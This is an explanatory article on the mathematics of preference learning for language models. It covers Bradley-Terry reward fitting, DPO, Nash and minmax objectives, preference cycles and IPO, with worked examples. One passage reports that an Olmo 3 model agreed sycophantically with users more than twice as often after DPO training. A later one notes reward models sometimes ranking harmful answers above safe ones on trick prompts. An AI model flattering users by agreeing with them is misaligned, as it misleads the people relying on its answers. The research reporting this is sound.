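# Why learning from general preferences is a minmax problem for language models, and what that costs

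## What is minimised when a language model is trained under the Bradley-Terry assumption?

Preference learning is a stage of training that aims to make a language model give answers that people, or other models acting as judges, pick over the alternatives. It comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate worked examples. The training data consists of comparisons in which a judge sees two answers to the same question and picks one.

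The difficulty of the training problem depends on what the developers assume about those picks. If they assume that every answer has a hidden score and that judges tend to pick the answer with the higher score, training means minimising a function, as it does in most of machine learning. If they assume that the picks may follow any pattern, the usual goal is a way of answering that no rival way of answering beats. Finding it is a minmax problem, which means minimising a function over one variable while maximising it over another. The hidden-score assumption is older and more common.

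### Comparisons and the preference function

A user sends the model a prompt, x, and the model returns a response, y. Both are sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model writes the response one token at a time, computing at each step a probability for every possible next token. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities computed for its tokens. A language model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), this distribution is called a policy and written π(y|x).

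Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) give an example of a compared pair in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response drafts a polite apology and promises a new date. The other advises the student to cite a lack of time and let the professor deal with it. The judge picks the apology, which adds one record to the dataset, consisting of the prompt, the winner y_w and the loser y_l.

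Asking people to compare two responses, instead of rating each from one to ten, is a way to handle inconsistent ratings, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), but people still disagree about which response is better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that the contractors who labelled their training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A probability therefore describes a pair better than a single verdict does. The preference function P(y ≻ y'|x) is the probability that a randomly chosen judge prefers y to y' as a response to prompt x, and P(y ≻ y'|x) and P(y' ≻ y|x) sum to 1. If eight judges in ten prefer y, the first is 0.8 and the second is 0.2.

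Either a person or a model can judge preference pairs, and developers can also label them by a fixed rule. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes preference data of the last two kinds for the open model Olmo 3. For 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the winner and loser from the outputs of a pool of 23 models. For another 125,000, the developers counted the output of a 32-billion-parameter model as the winner over that of a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a commercial model, also lists preference data for reinforcement learning among the training text.

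### The Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response has a score, or reward, r(x,y), and that

P(y ≻ y'|x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.731 and a lead of two gives 0.881. Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to Ernst Zermelo, who wrote of "playing strengths" in 1929, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952.

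This formula can be derived from a model of how judges choose. Suppose a judge perceives each response's score with a random error and picks the response that looks better. If the errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probability that the judge picks y over y' is the sigmoid of the difference in their true scores. Under this model, cycles in which most judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A cannot occur.

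The loss follows from maximum likelihood. Let r_φ be a reward model with adjustable parameters φ, and suppose the dataset holds N independent comparisons. The model gives the recorded outcome of each one the probability σ(r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l)), and the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms. The best φ makes that product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the maximum into a minimum:

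L(φ) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r_φ(x,y_w) − r_φ(x,y_l)).

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Bradley-Terry assumption is the most common basis for training a reward model. The reward model is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number.

This is ordinary classification. The input is a pair of responses, the label records which one won, and L is the cross-entropy loss that a spam filter might use. Fang and colleagues point out that, for a fixed list of items, this is logistic regression on an input with +1 in the place of one item, −1 in the place of the other and zeros elsewhere. A pair with equal scores contributes log 2, or 0.693, to the loss. The contribution is 0.127 if the winner's score is two points higher than the loser's, and 2.127 if it is two points lower.

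In the example of the student's email, judges prefer the apology eight to two. If d is the apology's lead in score, the average loss is −0.8 log σ(d) − 0.2 log σ(−d). The loss falls from 0.693 at d = 0 to a minimum of 0.500 at d = log 4, or about 1.39, where σ(d) equals 0.8, the share of judges who prefer the apology. It cannot reach zero because the judges disagree.

With one free score per item, the loss is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one. Fang and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 result that the minimum is finite and unique exactly when, however the items are divided into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one in the other. A response that never loses breaks this condition, and its fitted score grows without limit unless the loss includes a small penalty on large scores. A neural reward model lacks the guarantee that convexity provides, because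 its loss is not convex in the network's weights, but this is normal in deep learning and not specific to preferences.

Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. Their reward models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied the training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. The first figure nearly equals the rate at which labellers agreed with each other, but a model's accuracy can exceed that rate. If judges split 84 to 16 on every pair, two of them would agree only about 73% of the time, while a model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 84% of the time.

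### From scores to a policy

A reward model only grades responses. The next step changes the policy so that it produces responses with high grades, without straying far from the reference policy π_ref, which is normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. For a given prompt the objective is

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over responses drawn from π. The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the same responses; it is zero when the two policies coincide and positive otherwise. The number β sets the price of departure. There is a practical reason to charge one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text on which its makers fitted it, and without the penalty the policy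 may also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

Maximising J is the same as minimising −J, and the minimum has an exact formula. Dividing by β and writing out the divergence gives

−J(π)/β = E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) − r(x,y)/β].

Now define a new policy by reweighting the reference,

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The last two terms inside the average are then −log π_opt(y|x) − log Z(x), and the whole expression becomes

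−J(π)/β = KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x).

The policy π appears only in the divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the unique solution. The loss −J(π) exceeds its minimum by exactly β KL(π ‖ π_opt), so any fall in the loss brings π closer to π_opt, as measured by that divergence.

Three responses with rewards 1, 0 and −1 make a small example. The reference is uniform and β = 1.

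| Response | Reward | Reference probability | exp(r/β) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.333 | 2.718 | 0.665 |
| B | 0 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.245 |
| C | −1 | 0.333 | 0.368 | 0.090 |

The optimal policy has an expected reward of 0.575 and a penalty of 0.266, so its J is 0.309. The reference policy has J = 0. A policy that always answers A gets a reward of 1 but has a penalty of log 3, about 1.099, so its J is about −0.099, slightly worse than no training. The optimal policy puts more than 99.99% of its probability on A when β = 0.1, whereas it stays close to the reference when β = 10, with probabilities of 0.367, 0.332 and 0.301.

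Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows more than 10^510 different hundred-token responses. Developers therefore approach the optimum by gradient steps, sampling responses from the current policy, scoring them and adjusting the parameters. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update. PPO usually needs a second network, the critic, which reduces the noise in the updates by estimating the expected reward. The critic helps with the same minimisation and has no opposing objective.

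### One loss instead of two

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the sampling. Their method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), reads the closed form backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The intractable term depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains contains nothing but policies. Putting the trainable policy π_θ, with parameters θ, in place of π_opt and substituting into the Bradley-Terry loss yields

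L_DPO(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

In the table, the logarithm of 0.665/0.245 is 1, which is the difference between the rewards of A and B, so the policy alone reproduces the preference probability of 0.731. Training is again binary classification, with the language model as the classifier. Each gradient step raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser, and the step is larger when the current policy ranks the pair wrongly.

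Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and PPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using models of up to 6 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. Against human-written summaries, DPO had a win rate of about 61% and PPO 57%. Zeng and colleagues cite a later comparison on dialogue data in which PPO won 42% of the contests, DPO won 30% and the rest were ties. They also show with a toy example that the two methods are not equivalent. The reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ half the probability each and y₃ none, and the only comparison in the data favours y₁ over y₂. The two-step method puts all the probability on y₁. But the DPO loss is just as low for a policy that gives y₂ no probability and y₃ most of it, even though the data contain no information about y₃. DPO is therefore a reliable substitute for the two-step method only when the comparisons cover the responses well. Developers still use DPO, often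 as one stage among several. In the experiments of *Olmo 3* (2025), DPO followed by reinforcement learning on automatically checkable tasks gave the best overall results.

Despite these differences, reward fitting, the policy step and DPO each adjust one set of parameters for one objective while everything else stays fixed. Each has a loss that falls, apart from sampling noise, as the optimisation succeeds, so an engineer can plot it and stop training when it levels off. The loss measures only success at the stated objective, not whether the model improves in other ways. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after its DPO stage as before it.

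### Games, best responses and equilibria

None of these objectives involves an opponent. Game theory studies problems that do, and rock-paper-scissors illustrates the basic terms. It is a two-player zero-sum game, which means that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Both players choose at the same time, and a win counts as 1, a tie as one half and a loss as 0. A player may randomise by choosing a probability distribution over moves, just as a policy is a probability distribution over responses. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent. Against someone who plays rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each, the best response is always to play paper, which scores 0.625 on average. But a player who always plays paper loses to scissors, which loses to rock, which loses to paper again. Both players stop having a reason to switch only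 at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. In rock-paper-scissors, both players then choose each move with probability one third, and no reply to that strategy scores more than one half on average.

Two language models that answer the same prompt before the same judge play a game of this kind. The payoff is the win rate, which is the average of the preference function over pairs of responses, one from each model. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and only the win rate matters, the game is trivial because the response with the highest score is a best response to every opponent, including itself. A developer can therefore find it without knowing the opponent.

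## Why does dropping the assumption turn the minimisation into a minmax problem?

That shortcut requires every response to have a score. Averaging several people's preferences may not produce such scores, as Zeng and colleagues show with three judges who rank three responses.

| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y₃ | y₁ | y₂ |
| 2 | y₂ | y₃ | y₁ |
| 3 | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |

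Judges 1 and 3 prefer y₁ to y₂, judges 2 and 3 prefer y₂ to y₃, and judges 1 and 2 prefer y₃ to y₁. A randomly chosen judge therefore prefers y₁ to y₂, y₂ to y₃, and y₃ to y₁, each with probability 2/3. Each judge is consistent, but their average preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same effect in elections in 1785. The way developers collect comparisons doesn't rule out such cycles, though how common they are in real data is an empirical question.

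No scores can reproduce this preference function, because they would have to satisfy r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁). If the dataset contains equally many comparisons of each pair, the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and so predicts 0.5 for every comparison. Its loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for the true probabilities.

Comparing some responses more often than others makes matters worse, because it can change which response scores highest. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a fitted Bradley-Terry model reproduces each response's average win rate against the pool of responses in the data. Suppose y₁ makes up half of that pool and the other two a quarter each. The average win rates are then 0.500 for y₁, 0.458 for y₂ and 0.542 for y₃, so y₃ gets the highest score. If y₂ makes up half of the pool instead,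 y₁ gets the highest score, even though the judges are the same.

### A policy that no rival beats

A model that always answers y₁ loses two contests in three to a model that always answers y₃. Always answering y₂ or y₃ also loses two in three to one of the other responses. But a model that gives each response a third of the time wins (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2 of its contests against any single response. A rival that mixes responses gets an average of those results, so it can't do better than 1/2 either. The uniform mixture is therefore the Nash equilibrium, as in rock-paper-scissors.

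"No rival beats it" is a goal that makes sense without scores. Munos and colleagues turn it into the objective of Nash learning from human feedback:

π* = arg max_π min_π' P(π ≻ π').

P(π ≻ π') is the win rate of π against π'. The inner minimum is π's win rate against the opponent it does worst against, and the outer maximum selects the policy whose worst win rate is highest. With the sign reversed, π minimises a loss that π' maximises, which is why the problem is called minmax.

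The worst result can never exceed 1/2, because a rival can always copy π and tie. It is less obvious that some policy reaches 1/2. In the cycle, a player who has to announce a single response in advance can be sure of winning only 1/3 of the time. If the opponent has to announce first, the same player can win 2/3 of the time. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that this advantage of moving second disappears once both players may randomise. In symbols, max min equals min max. The theorem applies because the win rate,

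P(π ≻ π') = Σ_y Σ_y' π(y) P(y ≻ y') π'(y'),

is linear in the probabilities of either policy while the other stays fixed. (The formulas from here on concern a single prompt and omit x.)

The game's symmetry then fixes its value. Let v be the highest win rate that the first player can guarantee. The second player has the same responses and the same judges, so it can also guarantee v, which holds the first player to at most 1 − v. By the theorem, v equals 1 − v, so v is 1/2. Every preference function therefore has a policy that no rival beats more than half the time.

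A Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each of the others, need not exist. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) adopts the Nash equilibrium for this reason. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that without a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium has to mix responses even when there is no KL penalty.

Munos and colleagues see mixing as an advantage because small changes in the population of judges then change the policy only slightly. Their example is a similar cycle with three types of judge, each with a firm opinion about one pair of responses and no preference about the rest. Suppose the types make up 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8% of the population. A reward model then scores y₁ slightly higher than the others, and a policy that only maximises reward always answers y₁, although y₂ beats it 65% of the time.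 If the first type grows to 36.3% and the others shrink to 31.8% each, the reward maximiser switches entirely to y₂. In the equilibrium, the probability of y₃ rises only from 30.3% to 36.3%, and those of y₁ and y₂ each fall from 34.8% to 31.8%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to reward maximisation, because the sudden switch happens only without the KL penalty. With the penalty, a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, the reward optimum for the first population would give y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of about 0.44, 0.24 and 0.32, and these would change smoothly with the population.

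There are also objections to the equilibrium itself. In the cycle of three judges, the uniform mixture gives every judge their last choice a third of the time. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) object that an average win rate cannot distinguish a response that most people find acceptable from one that some people love and others hate. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) call the objective pessimistic because it maximises performance against the worst possible opponent, and they doubt that this is always the right aim for a generative model.

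### The game with KL penalties

As in reward-based training, developers usually want the new policy to stay near the reference. Munos and colleagues charge both players for leaving it:

F(π, π') = P(π ≻ π') − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

The opponent's penalty has a plus sign because the opponent is trying to make F small. Charging both keeps the game symmetric.

The penalty also ensures that there is only one equilibrium, where otherwise there may be many. Without it, if two responses differ only in a final full stop and judges treat them identically, an equilibrium can divide its probability between them in any proportion. With the penalty, F is strictly concave in π and strictly convex in π', meaning it curves downwards in one policy and upwards in the other, with no flat stretches. This rules out a second equilibrium, and Maurice Sion's 1958 extension of the minimax theorem guarantees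 that one exists.

The game has only one equilibrium policy. Suppose that π_a and π_b were both equilibrium policies. Each guarantees its player a payoff of at least 1/2, so when they play each other, both get exactly 1/2. π_b also gets 1/2 against itself, and no policy gets more than that against π_b, so π_a and π_b would both be best responses to π_b. But the payoff against π_b is strictly concave in the policy played against it and so has a single maximum, which means π_a and π_b must be the same policy.

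The formula for this policy looks familiar. If π' stays fixed, π faces the penalised reward problem of the previous section, with P(y ≻ π'), the win rate of response y against π', as the reward. The best response therefore multiplies π_ref(y) by exp(P(y ≻ π')/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. At equilibrium both players use the same policy, so

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/β) / Z.

Horwitz and colleagues compare this equation with the solution for a reward model. The only difference is that the win rate P(y ≻ π*) replaces r(y). But r(y) is available before policy training begins, whereas P(y ≻ π*) depends on the policy the developer is trying to find. The equation is therefore a condition that π* must satisfy, and an algorithm has to search for a policy that satisfies it.

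In the three-judge cycle, suppose the reference policy gives y₁ a probability of 1/2 and y₂ and y₃ 1/4 each, and let β = 0.1. The equilibrium probabilities are then about 0.419, 0.230 and 0.352. Only y₃ gains probability, because it beats y₁, the most common response. A reward model that gave all three responses equal scores would leave the reference policy unchanged.

The penalty weakens the promise that no rival wins more than half the time. Since F(π*, π') is at least 1/2 for every rival π', the rival's win rate is at most

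1/2 + β [KL(π' ‖ π_ref) − KL(π* ‖ π_ref)].

A policy that stays as close to the reference as the equilibrium policy π* does cannot beat π*, but a policy that is further from the reference may. In the example, a model that always answers y₃ beats π* 53.2% of the time.

### Fitting the preference function is still a minimisation

Training without the Bradley-Terry assumption still has two stages, and the change affects only the second. In the first stage the developer fits a preference model P_φ, a network that takes the prompt and both responses and outputs a probability. The loss is

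L(φ) = −(1/N) Σ log P_φ(y_w ≻ y_l | x),

the same cross-entropy as before, with the network's output in place of the sigmoid of a score difference. Munos and colleagues suggest starting from a language model that already answers questions of the form "which of these two answers is better?" and refining it on human comparisons.

They also argue that such a model depends less on how the developer sampled the data. With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough network, minimising the loss gives the true preference probability for every pair in the data, however often the pair occurs. In the three-judge example, the model would learn 2/3 for each link of the cycle, whichever response was most common in the pool. With limited data, it would still be more accurate on the pairs it had seen more often.

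In its second stage, reward-based training looks for the policy parameters θ that minimise a single loss. Without the assumption, training has to minimise over θ and maximise over the parameters θ' of an opponent. Zeng and colleagues call this the method's drawback.

### When the players' terms separate

The opponent matters because of the form of the payoff. To see this, replace the preference probability in F with the difference of two rewards, r(y) − r(y'). The function becomes

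F(π, π') = E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (E_π'[r] − β KL(π' ‖ π_ref)) = J(π) − J(π'),

where E_π is the average over responses from π, and J is the penalised reward objective of the previous section. The first player raises F by raising J(π). The second lowers F by raising J(π'). These are two copies of the same problem, and neither contains the other player's policy, so a developer can solve it once and ignore the game. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) reaches the same conclusion for any game in which the payoff is a difference of ratings: since the choice of opponent does not affect the solution, training against one fixed opponent is enough.

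A general payoff u(y, y') enters F through the double sum

Σ_y Σ_y' π(y) u(y, y') π'(y'),

in which every term contains both policies. Suppose that this sum could nevertheless be split into a function of π plus a function of π'. Applying the split to policies that always give one response would show that u(y, y') is itself a function of y plus a function of y'. Payoffs of that kind are additive, and only they allow the players' problems to separate.

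With any other payoff, the value of a response depends on the opponent. In the cycle, y₁ wins 2/3 of the time against an opponent that answers y₂ and 1/3 of the time against one that answers y₃. Raising the probability of y₁ therefore improves the policy against the first opponent and harms it against the second. We can always define a single loss for π as its result against the opponent it does worst against, and minimise that. But that opponent changes as π changes, so every evaluation of the loss requires another optimisation.

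### How far a payoff is from additive

Koriyama and Liang measure how much of the payoff fails to separate. Their additive defect is the distance from u to the nearest additive payoff:

D(u) = min over f and g of max over y and y' of |u(y, y') − f(y) − g(y')|.

The functions f and g can be any bounded functions of a single response, and the maximum covers every pair of responses that the reference policy could produce. A defect of zero means the payoff separates exactly.

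Finding the best f and g is impractical when there are so many possible responses, but there is a simple test for payoffs in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so that u(y', y) = −u(y, y'). Take three responses a, b and c and add up the payoffs around the triangle:

u(a, b) + u(b, c) + u(c, a).

If u is a difference of scores, each score is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is zero. Let Δ be the largest absolute value of this sum over all triples. Koriyama and Liang prove that the defect D(u) lies between Δ/3 and Δ. The lower bound holds because each of the three payoffs differs from the nearest additive payoff by at most D(u), so their sum differs from zero by at most 3D(u).

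To prove the upper bound, let the score f̂(y) be the average payoff of y against responses from the reference policy. The error of the additive payoff f̂(y) − f̂(y') on any pair is an average of triangle sums, so it is at most Δ. The defect is the smallest error that any additive payoff can achieve, so it is also at most Δ.

For the three-judge cycle, we use the payoff P(y ≻ y') − 1/2, so that a tie counts as zero. Subtracting a constant does not change which strategies are optimal.

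| Payoff of row against column | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 |
| y₂ | −1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| y₃ | 1/6 | −1/6 | 0 |

The sum around the triangle is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/2, so the defect is at least 1/6. With a uniform reference policy, each response's average payoff is zero, so f̂ is zero everywhere and its largest error is 1/6. The defect is therefore exactly 1/6, which is also the largest payoff in the table, so scores explain nothing in this game.

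Koriyama and Liang show that when the defect is zero, the equilibrium of the penalised game is the reward solution with f̂ as the reward. If the defect is small but not zero, the equilibrium is close to that reward solution, with a correction that favours responses that do better against the reward solution than their scores predict. They checked this numerically with 20 artificial responses whose preferences combined scores with random pairwise effects, and the correction accurately accounted for the difference between the equilibrium and the reward solution. How fast some algorithms converge also depends on the defect.

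Because the measure takes the worst case over all pairs, one odd triple of very rare responses can make the defect large. Checking a sample of triples can prove that the defect is not zero, but cannot prove that it is zero.

A payoff can also be far from additive without any cycle. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. The order is clear, but the payoffs around the triangle sum to 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7, so no scores fit these numbers. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) makes this distinction for competitive games. Elo ratings are the chess scores that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Munos and colleagues cite an example from that paper in which Elo ratings put players in the wrong order although the game has no cycles.

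### Why Bradley-Terry preferences can still leave a defect

Koriyama and Liang show that when the Bradley-Terry model holds, whether the defect is zero depends on the choice of payoff. If the payoff is the log-odds of winning, log(P/(1 − P)), it equals r(y) − r(y'), and the defect is zero. But the objective of Munos and colleagues uses the probability itself, which is the sigmoid of that difference. Because the sigmoid is nonlinear, the payoff is no longer a difference of scores.

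The responses A, B and C from the previous section had rewards of 1, 0 and −1. A beats B and B beats C with probability 0.731 each, and A beats C with probability 0.881. After subtracting 1/2 from each probability, the sum around the triangle is 0.231 + 0.231 − 0.381 = 0.081. With a uniform reference, the defect is a third of that, 0.027, compared with a largest payoff of 0.381. For small rewards, the defect shrinks with the cube of the reward gap, while the payoff shrinks only in proportion to the gap. Halving all three rewards reduces the defect to 0.005 and the largest payoff to 0.231.

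The small defect changes the solution. The sigmoid has a slope of 1/4 at zero, so small reward differences produce payoffs about a quarter as large. A β of 1/4 in the game is therefore comparable to a β of 1 in the reward problem.

| Response | Reward | Reward optimum, β = 1 | Equilibrium of the win-rate game, β = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.665 | 0.620 |
| B | 0 | 0.245 | 0.256 |
| C | −1 | 0.090 | 0.124 |

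Both policies rank the responses in the same order, but the equilibrium is less concentrated on A. A's two-point lead over C raises its probability of being preferred by less than twice as much as its one-point lead over B does, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

The opponent matters less here than in a cycle, since it affects only the size of a higher-scoring response's advantage. Against an opponent whose response scores 0, responses that score 1 and 0 win 73.1% and 50% of the time. If the opponent's response scores −9, both win more than 99.98% of the time, so the difference almost vanishes. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* warns that training against a much weaker opponent fails because such a small difference leaves almost no gradient.

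When a constraint limits the available policies, the two objectives can disagree about which policy is better. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with scores of 0 for y₁, log 9 for y₂ and log 2 for y₃. The policy must give y₁ exactly twice the probability of y₂, a restriction that a strong KL penalty could approximate. Answering y₁ two thirds of the time and y₂ one third has an average reward of 0.732, the highest the constraint allows. Always answering y₃ has a lower average reward, 0.693, but it beats the first policy in 50/99 of comparisons, or 50.5%.

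The margin is tiny, but the reason for it is general. As a likely win becomes nearly certain, the average score keeps rising but the win rate hardly changes. A developer who trusts the Bradley-Terry model can use log-odds as the payoff and recover the reward problem exactly, but this is a choice to maximise the average score instead of the chance of winning.

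## Can the minmax problem be avoided by asking for less?

General preferences lead to a minmax problem only if the developer wants a policy that no rival beats. Other goals also make sense when preferences form cycles, and several of them can be met by solving a minimisation problem or finding a fixed point, which is a policy that some update rule leaves unchanged. The resulting policies can differ considerably from the equilibrium of the minmax problem.

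### Fitting scores that do not exist

Nothing stops a developer from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to comparisons that violate it. Suppose the developer draws both responses in every pair independently from a pool μ. As noted earlier, the fitted model then reproduces each response's average win rate against the pool, because the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero at the minimum:

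Σ_z μ(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z μ(z) P(y ≻ z).

The left-hand side, the model's prediction, is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher average win rate always gets a higher score. Voting theorists call this average the Borda score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved this ranking result for preference data in which judges differ for reasons hidden from the model. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation back to Zermelo.

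Borda scores favour broadly acceptable responses, which may not be the ones a majority prefers. Suppose 51% of judges prefer A to B, 51% prefer A to C, and 90% prefer B to C. A beats both rivals, but if the three responses are equally common in the pool, A, B and C have average win rates of 0.507, 0.630 and 0.363, so the reward model ranks B first. That choice is defensible because B loses to A only narrowly and is far more popular than C. Halpern and colleagues report the usual criticism, which is that the rule favours bland responses over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition.

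A ranking that depends on how many paraphrases the pool contains is harder to defend. Suppose we add to the three-judge cycle a copy of y₁ that judges treat identically, and sample all four responses equally often. Then y₁ and its copy make up half the pool, so y₃ again ranks first. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce such near-duplicates all the time. In the equilibrium without a KL penalty, y₁ and its copy together still have a probability of one third.

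Even the Borda rule fails when the developer does not draw the pairs independently. According to *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026), the fit minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and fitted preference probabilities, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often they appear in the data. Pairs that never appear therefore have no influence. If the data from the cycle contain only comparisons of y₁ with y₂ and of y₂ with y₃, the Bradley-Terry model fits them perfectly but predicts that 80% of judges prefer y₁ to y₃, when only 33% do. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* also points out that which response ranks first depends on which pair is left out.

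The effect also appears outside chat. In *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare predicted outcomes of a simulated robot's push. They drew most of the candidates from the model's own predictions, and the best Bradley-Terry fit differed from the Borda order in 107 of 153 test conditions.

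The ranking also depends on how developers record the labels. Many record only the majority's verdict, not the split among judges. A reward model fitted to such labels ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. In the example above, this rule puts A first, and in the three-judge cycle it produces a tie.

Siththaranjan and colleagues represent disagreement between judges without introducing an opponent. Their model predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead of one number, and it can still be fitted by maximum likelihood. A developer can then use a low quantile of that distribution as the reward, which penalises responses that judges disagree about. The researchers tested this on data in which half the labels rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a model into harmful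 answers, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the low-quantile reward. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. The researchers did not train policies on these reward models.

### Playing against a fixed opponent

A developer can also drop the scores, keep the win rate and hold the opponent still. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, propose the objective

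maximise P(π ≻ μ) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where μ is a fixed policy, normally the one that produced the training responses. The optimum is the best response to μ under the KL penalty, π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ μ)/β)/Z, whether or not the preferences form cycles.

Their method, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), reaches that optimum directly from the comparisons, much as DPO does under the Bradley-Terry assumption. Let

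h(y, y') = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − log(π(y')/π_ref(y')).

At the optimum h(y, y') equals (P(y ≻ μ) − P(y' ≻ μ))/β, because Z cancels. IPO minimises the squared difference between the two sides. The developer does not know the average win rates, but the recorded picks can stand in for them, which gives the loss

L_IPO = (1/N) Σ (h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2β))².

The substitution works because h is one term for y minus the same term for y'. When we expand the square and average over many independent pairs, each response's term is multiplied only by that response's overall share of wins. Which response beat which doesn't otherwise affect the loss, and a cycle would show up only in that record. Azar and colleagues prove that the loss has a single minimum if the policy may be any distribution over the responses that μ produces, because the loss is quadratic in the policy's log-probabilities.

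IPO was designed mainly to fix a different problem. If y beats y' in every recorded comparison, the Bradley-Terry model fits the data best with an infinite gap between their scores, so DPO gives y' zero probability, however large β is. One response can easily win every comparison by chance when the data contain only one or two comparisons of the pair. If the two responses start out equally likely and β = 1, IPO raises the winner's probability from 50% to only 62%.

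The three-judge cycle shows what a fixed opponent leaves out. Suppose μ, which is also the reference policy, gives answer y₁ 40% of the time and the other two answers 30% of the time each.

| Response | Share in μ | Win rate against μ | IPO optimum, β = 0.01 | Equilibrium, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.196 | 0.334 |
| y₂ | 0.3 | 0.483 | 0.028 | 0.327 |
| y₃ | 0.3 | 0.517 | 0.777 | 0.339 |

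The best response to μ is y₃, which wins 51.7% of the time. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always answers y₃, so it loses two-thirds of the time to a rival that always answers y₂. With the small penalty in the table, that rival still beats the IPO policy 59.7% of the time, whereas no rival beats the equilibrium policy more than 50.1% of the time. In exchange for this weakness, the IPO policy gains less than two percentage points against μ.

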